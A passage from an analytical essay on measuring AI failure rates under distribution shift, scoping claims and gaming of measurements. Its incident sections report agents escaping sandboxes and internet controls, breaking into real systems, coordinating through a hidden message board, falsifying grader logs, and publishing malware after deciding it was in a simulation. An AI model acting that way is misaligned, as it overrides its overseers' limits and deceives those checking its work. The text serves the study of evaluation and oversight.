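about eleven times the old rate and just over the pass mark. The first bound holds with a lot to spare, and the second doesn't apply. It is more useful to test the feature separately. If the other 99.9% of traffic stays the same, the overall rate passes as long as the feature fails less than 0.9% of the time, and about 330 clean test conversations would establish that with 95% confidence. Bounding the original rate at $10^{-6}$ takes about 3 million. The developer should still report the feature's own rate, because a feature that only just met this condition would fail its users about 9,000 times as often as the rest of the product.

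If the developer knows how the mix has changed, it can reweight the old results instead of relying on a bound. Suppose coding makes up 10% of requests, and the model fails on 5 in a million coding requests and 0.56 in a million others, for an overall rate of 1 in a million. If coding grows to 30% and the requests within each group stay similar, the new rate is $0.3 \times 5 + 0.7 \times 0.56 \approx 1.9$ in a million. The bound with $W = 3$ would only have shown that the rate is at most 3 in a million.

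Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, use the same kind of reweighting, but to decide when a developer has tested enough that the next session is unlikely to reveal a new kind of failure. On records of real coding-agent sessions, it took about 3,000 sessions on average to certify that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. They can extend the guarantee to a different mix of tasks only if they know and can bound the ratio between the two distributions. They write that the problem would be hopeless if the chance of failure could change arbitrarily between draws, because past draws would carry no information about future ones.

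Both bounds also assume that a good response to a given context remains a good response. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that inputs can look the same while the right answer to them changes. For example, a coding assistant might recommend a software package that was safe in March but that criminals took over in May. Comparing old and new inputs would not reveal the problem, because the contexts are identical. *Available Guardrails* (2026) compares changes in the inputs with changes in the right answers, using a classifier that answers only when it is confident enough. When out-of-scope requests became more common, exact reweighting brought the classifier's precision back up from 75% to 93.5%, but it then answered fewer than half the requests. When the right answers changed instead, reweighting had no change in the inputs to correct for, and the classifier needed fresh labels.

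### What OpenAI's traffic data show

The bounds give worst cases, and ordinary changes in chat traffic seem to be much milder. In OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4, using older conversations from GPT-5.2 caused an error of at most about 2.5-fold, which was smaller than the error from imperfect simulation. A shift of that size would raise the running example from $10^{-6}$ to $2.5 \times 10^{-6}$, which still passes.

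Williams and colleagues also found that the median variation in measured rates was larger within a single model's deployment than between adjacent deployments. A claim about a model can therefore become outdated quickly even if the model hasn't changed. Above the 75th percentile, the variation between deployments was larger, so the biggest changes still tended to come with new models.

OpenAI also updated the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message, during these deployments. Williams and colleagues treat this as a confounder because not all the variation comes from users. If context in the claim means everything the model receives, a new system prompt is itself a distribution shift, but the developer controls it and can test it in advance.

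These findings affect which conversations a developer should sample. A sample from a long period covers more kinds of use and averages out seasonal changes, while one from a short, recent period is closer to the traffic the next model will receive. Williams and colleagues used long periods and now suspect that recent traffic would have been better.

Their data also come from a fairly stable setting. All the models belong to one series, and the sample excludes conversations with attached files, Codex traffic, and traffic from developers' own applications. They say the results are not evidence of robustness to step-changes in model capability. A chat model that gains control of a user's computer will meet contexts that no earlier record contains, and a factor of 2.5 from ordinary chat is no reason to expect a small effect there.

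### Systems that change their own inputs

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change in an algorithm's inputs caused by its own behaviour. Its main example is a news recommender that is scored on how well it predicts clicks. The system can raise its score by predicting better, or by making its audience easier to predict, either by changing people's interests or by driving some of them away. Such shifts aren't always bad. A good collision alarm also changes its own inputs, because drivers who hear it avoid the crash.

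Krueger and colleagues built a small test in which a learner predicts two numbers, and guessing too high on one makes the other easier to predict in the next round. Learners trained in the ordinary way didn't exploit this. Adding an outer loop that repeatedly copied the best-scoring learners could lead them to exploit it, although the scoring rule hadn't changed. In a simulated news service, the same loop made users' interests drift earlier and faster. Moving learners between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from changes it had caused, fixed the problem in the small test but not in the news service. A developer who keeps whichever version of a model has the lowest failure rate in use is running a similar loop and could unintentionally select for models that drive away users with difficult requests.

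An agent changes its inputs much faster than a recommender does, because everything it does becomes part of the context for its next step. Suppose an agent takes a bad step with probability $p = 10^{-6}$ after a good one, and with probability $r = 0.95$ after a bad one. Over a long run, the share of bad steps approaches

$$\frac{p}{p + 1 - r} \approx 2 \times 10^{-5}.$$

In five-step runs the average is $2.8 \times 10^{-6}$. A developer who tests the agent on five-step tasks would pass it under a limit of $10^{-5}$, but a customer who gives it thousand-step tasks would see twice the permitted rate, even though the model and the opening messages are the same.

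Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found a real case of this dependence. They had agents run a simulated hedge fund with instructions to maximise profit, under pressure from news and messages to favour low-emission companies. The older GPT-4o-mini drifted from its goal, but every newer model kept to it for 30 steps, apart from minor fluctuations. They then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had kept to the goal when they started fresh, continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal.

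A model's own history can have the same effect. When Menon and colleagues changed the instructed goal from profit to low emissions after 15 steps, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch. The experiments used only ten runs per condition, and a second set of experiments in a simulated emergency room suggested that the effect depends heavily on the environment. But the results show that two models can score the same on tests from a clean start even when one copes much worse with a bad history.

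Longer runs can also go wrong without an inherited mistake. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, reports results from Vending-Bench, in which agents manage a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a loop and rarely recovered. These collapses had no clear connection with the context window filling up, so a larger window probably wouldn't prevent them.

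OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives the clearest case from real use. During limited internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods, OpenAI saw failures that its existing tests had missed. In one case, the user told the model to post its results only on Slack, but the instructions in the task's documentation were to submit them publicly on GitHub. The sandbox, a barrier meant to block outside access, stopped the submission. Earlier models gave up at this point, but the new one spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one and made the submission. A test that scored single replies to contexts from earlier models' records would be unlikely to reveal this, because those records end where the earlier models stopped trying.

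Users also adapt. Someone who gets a good answer about a minor illness may later ask about a serious one. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), a mainly conceptual paper, argues that a user and a model shape each other's context over a long exchange, and that behaviour can drift even if the user is perfectly rational. It is still unclear how often this happens in practice.

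### A distribution that depends on the model

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, provide mathematics for such cases. In their main example, a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They therefore replace the fixed distribution of ordinary statistics with one that depends on the model in use. If $D_M$ is the distribution of contexts that results from deploying $M$, the mean failure rate becomes

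$$\bar q_M = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_M}\left[\,q_M(x)\,\right].$$

The model now affects both the responses and the inputs it receives. Running $M$ on an older model $Y$'s conversations estimates $\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_Y}[q_M(x)]$, which Perdomo and colleagues call a decoupled risk. This can differ from $M$'s average on its own inputs by enough to reverse a comparison between models. Suppose models A and B fail only with users in distress, and B handles them better, so more of them come to it. B can then fail more often than A in deployment, even though it fails less often on the same conversations.

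| Model and traffic | Share of users in distress | Failure rate with them | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A on its own traffic | 1% | $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-6}$ |
| B on A's traffic | 1% | $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| B on its own traffic | 3% | $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | $1.5 \times 10^{-6}$ |

B never behaves worse than A in any context, but its failure rate in use is 50% higher because people use it in harder contexts. It would be odd to call B less aligned for that reason. A comparison between models should use the same contexts for both, while an estimate of the harm a product will do has to use the traffic it will attract. A developer who reports only the harm estimate could lower it by making the product unhelpful to people with difficult problems.

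Developers usually respond to a changing distribution by retraining on the latest data. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges if the training objective is smooth and strongly convex (roughly bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point) and a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. Large neural networks don't have objectives of this shape, so a developer who fixes the observed failures after each release has no general guarantee that the failure rate will converge. The framework also assumes that the same model always produces the same distribution, no matter when someone deploys it. An election or a new tool can change the distribution even if the model stays the same, so a claim should specify the date as well as the model.

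### Expiry dates and re-testing

The simplest remedy is to give the claim an expiry date and list events that end it sooner, such as a new tool, a new group of users or a new system prompt. To choose the date, the developer has to guess how quickly unfamiliar contexts will arrive and how often the model will fail on them. In the running example, a measured rate of $10^{-6}$ leaves a margin of $9 \times 10^{-6}$ below the pass mark. If unfamiliar contexts grow by 0.02% of traffic each month and the model fails on 1% of them, they use up $2 \times 10^{-6}$ of the margin each month, and the claim lasts four and a half months. If the model always fails on them, the claim lasts less than two days. An expiry date is therefore only as reliable as the assumption about untested contexts, and the developer should state that assumption next to the date.

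Monitoring can replace some of the guesswork. Suppose the company grades a random million responses a day and re-tests the model whenever it finds five or more failures. At the original rate, it expects one failure a day and would re-test by chance about once every nine months. After the new feature raises the rate elevenfold, the chance of a re-test on the first day is above 98%. If the company grades only 10,000 responses a day, it needs 100 days to collect the same evidence. People also have to read the flagged responses before counting them, because the grader's false alarms could easily outnumber the real failures.

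Even good monitoring finds failures after they have happened. In *Available Guardrails*, 2,000 checks detected a 2.5% change in the right answers only 11.3% of the time. Changes in the inputs are often easier to spot. A feature with 0.1% of the traffic produces about 1,000 contexts in a million, and the company could notice them long before it had enough failures to count. Such a change is a reason to re-test, but it doesn't show that the model has become worse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly notes that a difference between distributions doesn't by itself establish failure, because failure depends on what changed and how robust the system is.

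For a system that shapes its own inputs, the re-test should use fresh contexts. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) addresses this problem in electricity networks. A controller's decisions move the grid into conditions that differ from the historical record, so a certificate based on that record can fail. The paper audits a fresh sample from current conditions, so there is no need to estimate how far they have moved. A developer can likewise sample this week's conversations without knowing $\delta$ or $W$, though the result will be out of date if the traffic changes next week.

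OpenAI's response to its long-running model followed this pattern. It paused access, built new tests from the failures it had seen, and trained the model to remember its instructions over long runs, where OpenAI had found it remembered them less well than in short ones. It also added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One missed command would have tried to kill every process the model had permission to kill, but it timed out first. A stricter grader might have rated it as more severe. Because the replay used situations OpenAI already knew about, it is better evidence that the company had fixed old failures than that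 new ones had become rarer.

### Limiting the inputs

A developer can also stop unfamiliar contexts from reaching the model by allowing only certain tools, accepting documents only from approved sources, or ending an agent's run after a fixed number of steps. In the earlier example, stopping every run after five steps holds the failure rate at $2.8 \times 10^{-6}$ instead of letting it approach $2 \times 10^{-5}$. Switching off the new feature returns the overall rate to $10^{-6}$. These limits make the product less useful, and a five-step limit would remove most of the value of an agent sold mainly for its ability to work alone for days.

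Limits also make the distribution depend on both the model and the setting $E$, so we should write it as $D_{M,E}$. The claim is then about the model in that setting, and the same model can be aligned in one setting and misaligned in another.

There are decent reasons to accept this. People use whole products, and a failure harms nobody if the setting reliably prevents it. It is also much easier for an outsider to check whether a tool is switched off than whether a model would misuse it. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that measurements of failure already depend on more than the model. Changing the testing method, scoring rule, assumed attacker or sampling method changes the measured rate of harm even when the model stays the same. Naming the setting makes one more of these dependencies explicit.

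The main argument against relying on limits is that it is easier to move a model to a new setting than to keep its limits in place there. Another company can connect the same model to different tools, and anyone who obtains the weights can remove every restriction. A limit can also hide a serious fault. If an agent would sabotage its work after a thousand steps, stopping it after five prevents the sabotage, but nobody should trust the model with longer tasks. The limits also have to withstand the model's own attempts to get around them. Carlsmith notes that methods of controlling a system's options have to improve as its abilities do, and the sandbox that had contained OpenAI's earlier models contained the new one for an hour.

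Whether to accept an alignment claim that relies on limits should depend on who controls the setting. A company that runs its model only on its own servers can reasonably say that the product is aligned within stated limits, provided the claim lapses when the limits change. It shouldn't shorten this to "the model is aligned." A developer that publishes a model's weights can't enforce limits on how others use it, so its claim has to hold for the model without them.

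## Choosing the distribution and preventing it from being gamed

"The deployment distribution" can refer to many distributions, depending on what a developer counts as one context, whose use they include and which weeks they sample. Each of these choices can change the failure rate even if the model stays the same.

### One month of use, four failure rates

Suppose a model handles a million conversations in a month. Of these, 990,000 are chats with a single response, and 10,000 are agent sessions of 500 actions each. The model fails in one chat in 100,000, or about 10 chats. It also fails in 1% of agent sessions, or 100 sessions, with one bad action in each.

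| What the developer counts | Failures | Total | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats only | 9.9 | 990,000 | $10^{-5}$ |
| All responses and actions | 109.9 | 5,990,000 | $1.8 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| All conversations | 109.9 | 1,000,000 | $1.1 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| Agent sessions only | 100 | 10,000 | $10^{-2}$ |

All four rates are correct, but if the pass mark is $10^{-5}$, the model passes only when the developer leaves agents out. The rate per action is about a sixth of the rate per conversation because a failed session adds 500 actions to the total but only one failure. If each failed session contained 20 bad actions rather than one, the rate per action would be $3.4 \times 10^{-4}$, about three times the rate per conversation.

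The choice of distribution can also change which of two models looks better. Suppose a competing model fails in half as many chats but in 1.2% of agent sessions. It looks better on chats alone, but its failure rate over all conversations is $1.25 \times 10^{-4}$, which is higher than the first model's.

The right unit depends on who will use the rate. Someone designing a monitor that checks individual actions needs the rate per action, while a customer about to hand over a task needs the rate per session. A customer who runs 20 sessions a month would care most about the chance of at least one failure that month, which is 18% if the sessions are independent.

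In their study of ChatGPT, Williams and colleagues sampled user messages rather than whole conversations, so a conversation with 40 user messages counts 40 times as much as a conversation with one. This is a sensible way to estimate how often a reply goes wrong, but it doesn't show what share of users ever receive a bad one.

### What OpenAI left out of its sample

The same study shows how much a real sample can exclude. It covers only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It leaves out temporary chats, employees' conversations, ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex, conversations with attached files, and the API, through which other companies build OpenAI's models into their own products. Williams and colleagues give an explicit reason only for excluding attachments, which their software couldn't yet process. Privacy commitments may explain some of the other exclusions.

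The paper acknowledges that its rates best represent this filtered slice of traffic. The excluded traffic differs in ways that could affect misbehaviour. Attached files bring in text the user may not have written or even read, companies that use the API write their own system prompts, and Codex can run commands.

The failure rate over all traffic is a weighted average of the rates in the included and excluded parts. If the excluded part is 30% of traffic and the model fails there ten times as often, the overall rate is 3.7 times the reported one. If the model fails equally often in both parts, the exclusion makes no difference. A reader can't tell these cases apart without knowing how much traffic is missing and roughly how often the model fails there, so a developer should at least publish the share of traffic each exclusion removes.

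None of this means that OpenAI chose its exclusions to get a better result. The main sample leaves out employees, but Williams and colleagues studied Codex separately, using only tasks from OpenAI's own staff. The Codex sample was also limited to tasks for which the researchers had the complete state of the code.

### Whether testing, training and internal use count

Williams and colleagues call their coworkers' use of Codex an internal deployment and consider it essential to assess the risks of such deployments in advance. Similarly, according to IT Brief UK, OpenAI said it had "deployed iteratively" when describing the long-running model that got around its sandbox, even though only a limited group inside the company had access. So OpenAI, at least, seems to count use by its own staff as deployment.

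Tests and training runs are harder to classify. In 2026, several of them led to models reaching real systems that belonged to other people.

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and it was running with fewer safeguards than the company's public products. Staff from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated separately. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates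 that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other shared an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The models had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company, although the instructions for each test described a simulation with no internet access.

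On 20 September, a model that OpenAI was training to search for information got past a restriction on internet access and sent questions to a public chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the run should have stopped automatically but didn't. Staff stopped it about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI describes a similar problem in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which GPT-5.6 Sol used real external accounts and services that it didn't need for the task.

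Later findings suggest that these weren't isolated cases. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Three weeks after OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October, METR and Redwood Research disclosed further weaknesses in its internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

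A definition over user traffic would have left out all these contexts, because no user took part in them. OpenAI says the July events didn't affect customer data or how its products worked. ChatGPT could have had a perfect record that month despite the attack on Hugging Face.

A decent argument for leaving tests out is that evaluators deliberately put models in situations where they might fail, often with safeguards switched off, so counting every failure would make a developer look worse the more carefully it tested. Road accident statistics similarly exclude crash tests. But a failure that causes harm outside the test should count, just as those statistics should include an accident in which a test car broke out of the laboratory and hit someone.

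A better criterion is whether the model's actions could affect people or systems outside the test, which must be judged by what the model could reach, not what its developer believed it could reach. OpenAI and Anthropic both thought their models were cut off from the internet, so a scope based on their beliefs would have excluded these incidents too.

The developer should also report such contexts separately. Six bad runs in 141,006 is a rate of $4.3 \times 10^{-5}$, more than four times the pass mark in the running example. If the developer combined those runs with a billion ordinary prompts, they would add only $6 \times 10^{-9}$ to the overall rate, which is too little to notice.

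A separate report should also specify the safeguards. Anthropic's models ran without the filters and monitoring that accompany its public releases, and Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked what happened. The runs are therefore evidence about the models, not the finished products. Anthropic also considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. This is fairly convincing for the research model that stopped once it realised its target was real, but less so for Claude Opus 4.7, which recognised in all four of its runs that it was attacking a real system and continued.

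### Where European law draws the line

EU lawmakers faced a similar problem of scope in the AI Act. Article 9(2) requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to assess the risks of both using a system for its "intended purpose" and "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Article 3(12) defines the intended purpose as the use that the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions of use, as set out in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems, including other AI systems.

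A definition based only on intended purpose would let a company decide which uses count. The company could describe its product as a tool for sorting job applications and ignore what happens when an employer uses it to choose which staff to dismiss. The law doesn't require good behaviour in every possible context, but it does require the company to consider such a use if it is reasonably foreseeable, even if the manual excludes it.

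A kind of misuse can be easy to foresee and still very rare. Article 3(2) accounts for frequency by defining risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The result somewhat resembles the harm-weighted definition discussed earlier, applied to a scope that courts and regulators can dispute. This approach works less well for a general chatbot, whose intended purpose may be almost anything a person could type.

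The Act can cover internal use, because under Article 3(11) a system enters service when a provider supplies it for its own use in the EU. Article 2(8) exempts most testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions, which Article 3(57) describes as taking place outside a laboratory or simulated environment. It is unclear how the exemption would apply to a test that the developer believed was a simulation but that reached real companies.

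Article 55(1)(b) comes closer to covering the 2026 incidents. It requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones, to assess risks that may come from developing a model as well as from selling or using it. It is less clear whether this requirement applies to a research model that its developer never puts on the market.

The definitions have applied since 2 February 2025 and Article 55 since 2 August 2025. The duties for high-risk systems, including Article 9, don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment moved them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

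### How developers and models can game the measurement

The simplest way to game a restricted claim is to choose the distribution after looking at the results. Suppose a model's true failure rate is $2 \times 10^{-5}$, twice the pass mark. A developer takes ten samples of 100,000 conversations each, from different weeks, countries or products. Each sample contains two failures on average, but has a 13.5% chance of containing none. The chance that at least one of the ten contains none is

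$$1 - (1 - e^{-2})^{10} \approx 77\%.$$

The developer could then report that sample, describe its scope accurately, and claim a clean result. The report would be true, but it would mislead a reader who didn't know about the other nine samples.

A developer can also change the scope between reports. In the example with four failure rates, the rate over all conversations was $1.1 \times 10^{-4}$. If the developer moved agent sessions into a separate product the following month and reported only on chats, the reported rate would fall to $10^{-5}$, which would look like an elevenfold improvement even though the model hadn't changed. This can happen without bad intent, because companies reorganise their products for many reasons.

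Training on the measured part of the traffic is harder to spot, because the model does improve there. Suppose the developer measures 80% of traffic, where the model fails at a rate of $10^{-5}$, and ignores the other 20%, where it fails at $10^{-4}$. Training on the measured part reduces the failure rate there to $10^{-6}$ but leaves the rest unchanged. The reported rate falls by 90%, while the rate over all traffic falls only about a quarter, from $2.8 \times 10^{-5}$ to $2.1 \times 10^{-5}$.

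The developer may also have little idea how far the training carries over to other contexts. According to Business Standard, OpenAI said after the September incident that its reward signal had already correctly penalised the behaviour. The model did it anyway, and OpenAI decided not to resume its training.

A model can also distort the measurement without its developer's help. The usual worry is that it recognises a test and behaves better than it would in real use. METR found more direct interference in the July incident. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they looked for ways to cheat. They believed that a grader would read the records of their actions to see how they had reached their answers, so they researched ways to falsify, edit or delete those records. About 7% of the records that METR checked contained successful falsifications, all on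 a small scale. According to OpenAI, the grader didn't check how agents had reached their answers, so tampering with the records didn't improve their scores.

Anthropic's incidents show that a model can also behave worse when it believes it is being tested. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing malicious software would be wrong if the internet it could see was real. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was in 2026, and published the software, which ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic thinks that going to such lengths was less than ideal, whatever the model believed. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a model that suspects a test will always look safer than it is. A model may also mistake a real situation for a test and do something it would otherwise have considered wrong.

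### Declaring the scope in advance

A developer has to declare the distribution before the results are known, so that it can't choose among them. The declaration should specify the unit of counting, the products, the dates and the weights, and give the reason for each exclusion. It should also specify what happens if the developer launches a new product or splits an old one during the measurement period.

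The preregistered forecasts for GPT-5.4 were a fairly good example. Williams and colleagues fixed a measurement window from 7 to 21 days after release, so they couldn't switch to a quieter fortnight unnoticed. Their amendment in April changed the forecasts but not the window, the categories or the scoring rule. The registration also made it much easier for outsiders to see how the team's later corrections affected the result.

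But a developer can declare a bad scope in advance and keep to it. Registration also requires some trust. OpenAI controls the data, so only it can verify that nobody on the team saw the outcomes before filing the amendment.

Preregistration doesn't help much if the developer trains on the measured slice. The developer can keep the test contexts secret from the people who train the model, or draw new ones for each measurement. Neither step covers traffic outside the declared scope, so the developer also needs to test some of it from time to time. In the example above, even a sample of 100,000 conversations from the ignored 20% would contain about ten failures, enough to show that something was wrong.

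### Checking predictions after release

Checking new traffic after release is a good way to find out whether an improvement was confined to the training examples. It also helps with models that recognise tests, because it measures the behaviour in real use that the tests were supposed to predict. A developer that publishes its forecast before the check can't quietly adjust it to match the results.

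The check can reveal a bad exclusion only if it covers more than the forecast does. If both leave out agents, the forecast can be accurate for years while agents fail in 1% of sessions. The developer could apply the same graders to a small sample of sessions from each excluded product, with the customers' consent where necessary.

Such checks depend on people reading the records and understanding what they find. Anthropic's earliest incidents happened in April, but it found them only in late July, after OpenAI's disclosure. By then, neither of the two affected organisations it had managed to reach had noticed anything. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't understand how significant this was, and the company restarted its tests after repairing the affected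 system.

### Giving outsiders access to the data

Outsiders with access can check the part of the process that registration leaves to trust. METR's investigation is a useful example because METR described the terms in unusual detail. It took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of the models, which it valued at about $400,000. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning.

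OpenAI still controlled much of the scope. It set the dates that the investigation covered and left out the earlier incidents during training and the later break-in to its own infrastructure. It could also remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators were originally due to spend two days on site. OpenAI invited them back after they questioned how it had put the data together, and again after they pointed out that the data were incomplete. It then gave them a more comprehensive set. An outsider who accepted the first sample would have analysed a distribution that the developer had chosen, perhaps without knowing what was missing.

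Access can reduce independence in other ways. METR says it knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. It also had so much data that it had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to establish which models were involved, under what conditions and with which safeguards, and whether particular training runs caused the behaviour. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months.

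Companies have good reasons to limit access to ordinary user traffic. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and employers, and removing names doesn't always make a long conversation anonymous. Sheahan and Carroll note that AI companies usually cannot share this traffic with outside researchers because the conversations are private. Publishing records can also harm others, and Anthropic planned to release only one lightly redacted record of its incidents, to protect the organisations involved.

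Companies can also object on commercial grounds that records of a model's reasoning could help competitors copy it, and that details of traffic could reveal which products are growing. OpenAI limited METR's report to thirty direct excerpts of the models' reasoning, citing intellectual property. These objections are reasonable, but a company could also use them to hide something, and an outsider can't easily tell whether it is doing so.

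A compromise is to let the outsider choose the sample and the grading instructions while the company keeps the conversations. The outsider could ask for a random 100,000 conversations from each product, and company staff would run the grader and return only the counts, so nobody outside would read a private conversation. To check that the company was running the grader properly, the outsider could secretly add a hundred invented conversations with known failures and see how many the company reported. Confirming that the company had drawn the sample from all its traffic would still require an inspection of its systems. Public chat data avoid the privacy problem, but they are a poor substitute for records of agents' work.

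### Reporting several distributions side by side

If outsiders can't see the traffic, a developer can at least make it harder to hide one part behind another. Instead of a single rate of $1.1 \times 10^{-4}$, the developer in the example could report one failure in 100,000 chats and one in 100 agent sessions. A customer could then calculate a rate for their own use. If a fifth of a customer's conversations were agent sessions, it would be

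$$0.8 \times 10^{-5} + 0.2 \times 10^{-2} \approx 0.2\%,$$

about 18 times the developer's average.

The separate rates also make it easier to see when a developer changes which uses it counts. If agents become a new product, the report should keep their row, and readers would notice if it disappeared. Internal use and tests that could reach outside systems should have their own rows, with the number of runs, the model version and the safeguards in force. For traffic the developer couldn't measure, the row should give its share of use and leave the failure rate blank.

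Publishing many rates makes selective reporting easier, because the developer can quote whichever is lowest. The developer should therefore name one rate in advance as the basis for its claim and set a limit for each of the others. It should also avoid dividing the data too finely. If a category contains 300 conversations without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as 1%, so a table with a hundred such categories would look thorough but provide little evidence about rare failures in any of them.
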